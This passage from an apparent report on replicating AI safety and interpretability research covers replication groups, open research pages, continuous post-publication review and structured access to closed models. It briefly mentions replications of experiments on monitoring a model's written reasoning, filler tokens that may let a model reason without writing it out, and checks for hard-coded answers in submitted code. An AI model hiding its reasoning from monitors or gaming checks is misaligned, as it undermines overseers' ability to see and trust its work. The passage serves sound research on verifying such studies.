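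The group chooses papers by their influence on debate, how much other research depends on them, how likely they seem to fail replication, the cost of replicating them and how recent they are. These criteria are sensible for a small budget, but because they favour papers that seem likely to fail, the group's failure rate won't show how reliable the field is as a whole. The founder expects most replications to confirm the original with at most two very minor problems.

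Some readers of the plan doubted that the group was needed. One argued that important results attract critics anyway, and another said that AI companies probably repeat useful experiments internally. The founder replied that outsiders never see these internal checks, and that it is better to find a problem before others build on the result. When asked for an example of a paper that an early replication would have improved, the founder named a study of adversarial training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's own researchers later said that parts of the write-up had been misleading. The example shows that influential papers can mislead, but it is weak evidence that an outside group is needed to correct them.

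The group ran its first summer fellowship in 2026. It reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for the newer GPT-5.5. It also ran into unpublished or incomplete code and settings that differed from the paper's, and found that writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering. The group estimates that once a replication works, repeating it on a new model costs between $0 and $5,000, and it plans to try this with one part-time student. It also sees value in repeating an experiment on filler tokens, which are innocuous text that may let a model do extra reasoning without writing it out. Neither that experiment nor Google's tests whether a plan can be read from a network's activations.

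### Open project pages and continuous reviewing

Other proposals would make unfinished work visible. ARBOR is a project by David Bau's interpretability laboratory where people post research questions about reasoning models, look for collaborators and share partial results. This could help someone whose experiment stalled or who has no time to write a paper. It could also put off researchers who fear being scooped, although a dated public page would help them prove they had an idea first. Lan and colleagues, who describe the project, do not report how many of its pages have led to finished research.

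Their own proposal, continuous reviewing, would focus on checking claims after publication. People could comment on a single graph or add one missing test without reviewing a whole paper. To encourage this, the platform would record each person's reviews, negative results and small corrections in a public portfolio, much as GitHub records contributions to software. Useful practices would become guidelines in stages. Someone would propose a rule, such as running a particular test on every circuit, and others would attach evidence for or against it. Professional auditors could later adopt the rules that the evidence supported.

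The platform would also trace what each claim depends on. For instance, when Nanda found that relabelling the Othello squares gave a linear result, the platform could have sent a warning to everyone following claims built on the original conclusion. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could help trace long chains of dependent claims, with people checking their work.

None of this has been tested. Lan and colleagues say the platform depends on active users and that they have not yet gathered any. The portfolios are the weakest part of the plan, because they reward people only if employers come to value them.

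In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founder of Second Look Research also doubts that open discussion is enough, arguing that outsiders rarely engage closely enough to confirm a finding and that an author with 50 papers can't be expected to answer every criticism. The chess dispute on LessWrong is a partial counterexample, since an unpaid critic ran new tests on the released network and a co-author replied. But the disputed claim was unusually prominent and its materials unusually complete, so the case is weak evidence that volunteers would check an ordinary paper.

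### Access to closed models without their weights

With structured access, outsiders test a model under conditions set by its developer, who keeps the weights. How useful this is for checking planning claims depends on what the outsiders can do.

| Access | Tests it permits |
|---|---|
| Submit prompts and read the text | Behavioural tests only |
| Also receive activations | New probes, but no test of whether the model uses what they find |
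| Also request changes to activations | Patching and steering |

The last kind is technically feasible, since researchers already use NNsight to run interpretability experiments remotely on open models. A company would have more to worry about, because activations might reveal something about how its model works. It could limit the number of requests or return only the text the model writes after an intervention.

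Hicsonmez and colleagues describe another version, in which authors upload their code, model and data to a secure server run by a third party. The server would run the experiment and produce a report, and a language model would check the code for tricks such as hard-coded answers. Hicsonmez and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen soon because the server would be expensive and complicated to run.

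A cheaper option would be for the company to run the tests that outsiders request. Readers would have to trust the company's report, but the outsiders could make selective reporting harder by choosing the prompts and publishing them in advance. All of these arrangements remain proposals for the claim about Haiku's rhymes.

Access would also have to last, because a company can update or retire a hosted model at any time, whereas a published checkpoint stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy. A second team that got a different result a year later would need to know that it had tested the same weights. An access agreement for a published claim should therefore name the exact version of the model and guarantee access to it for a fixed period.
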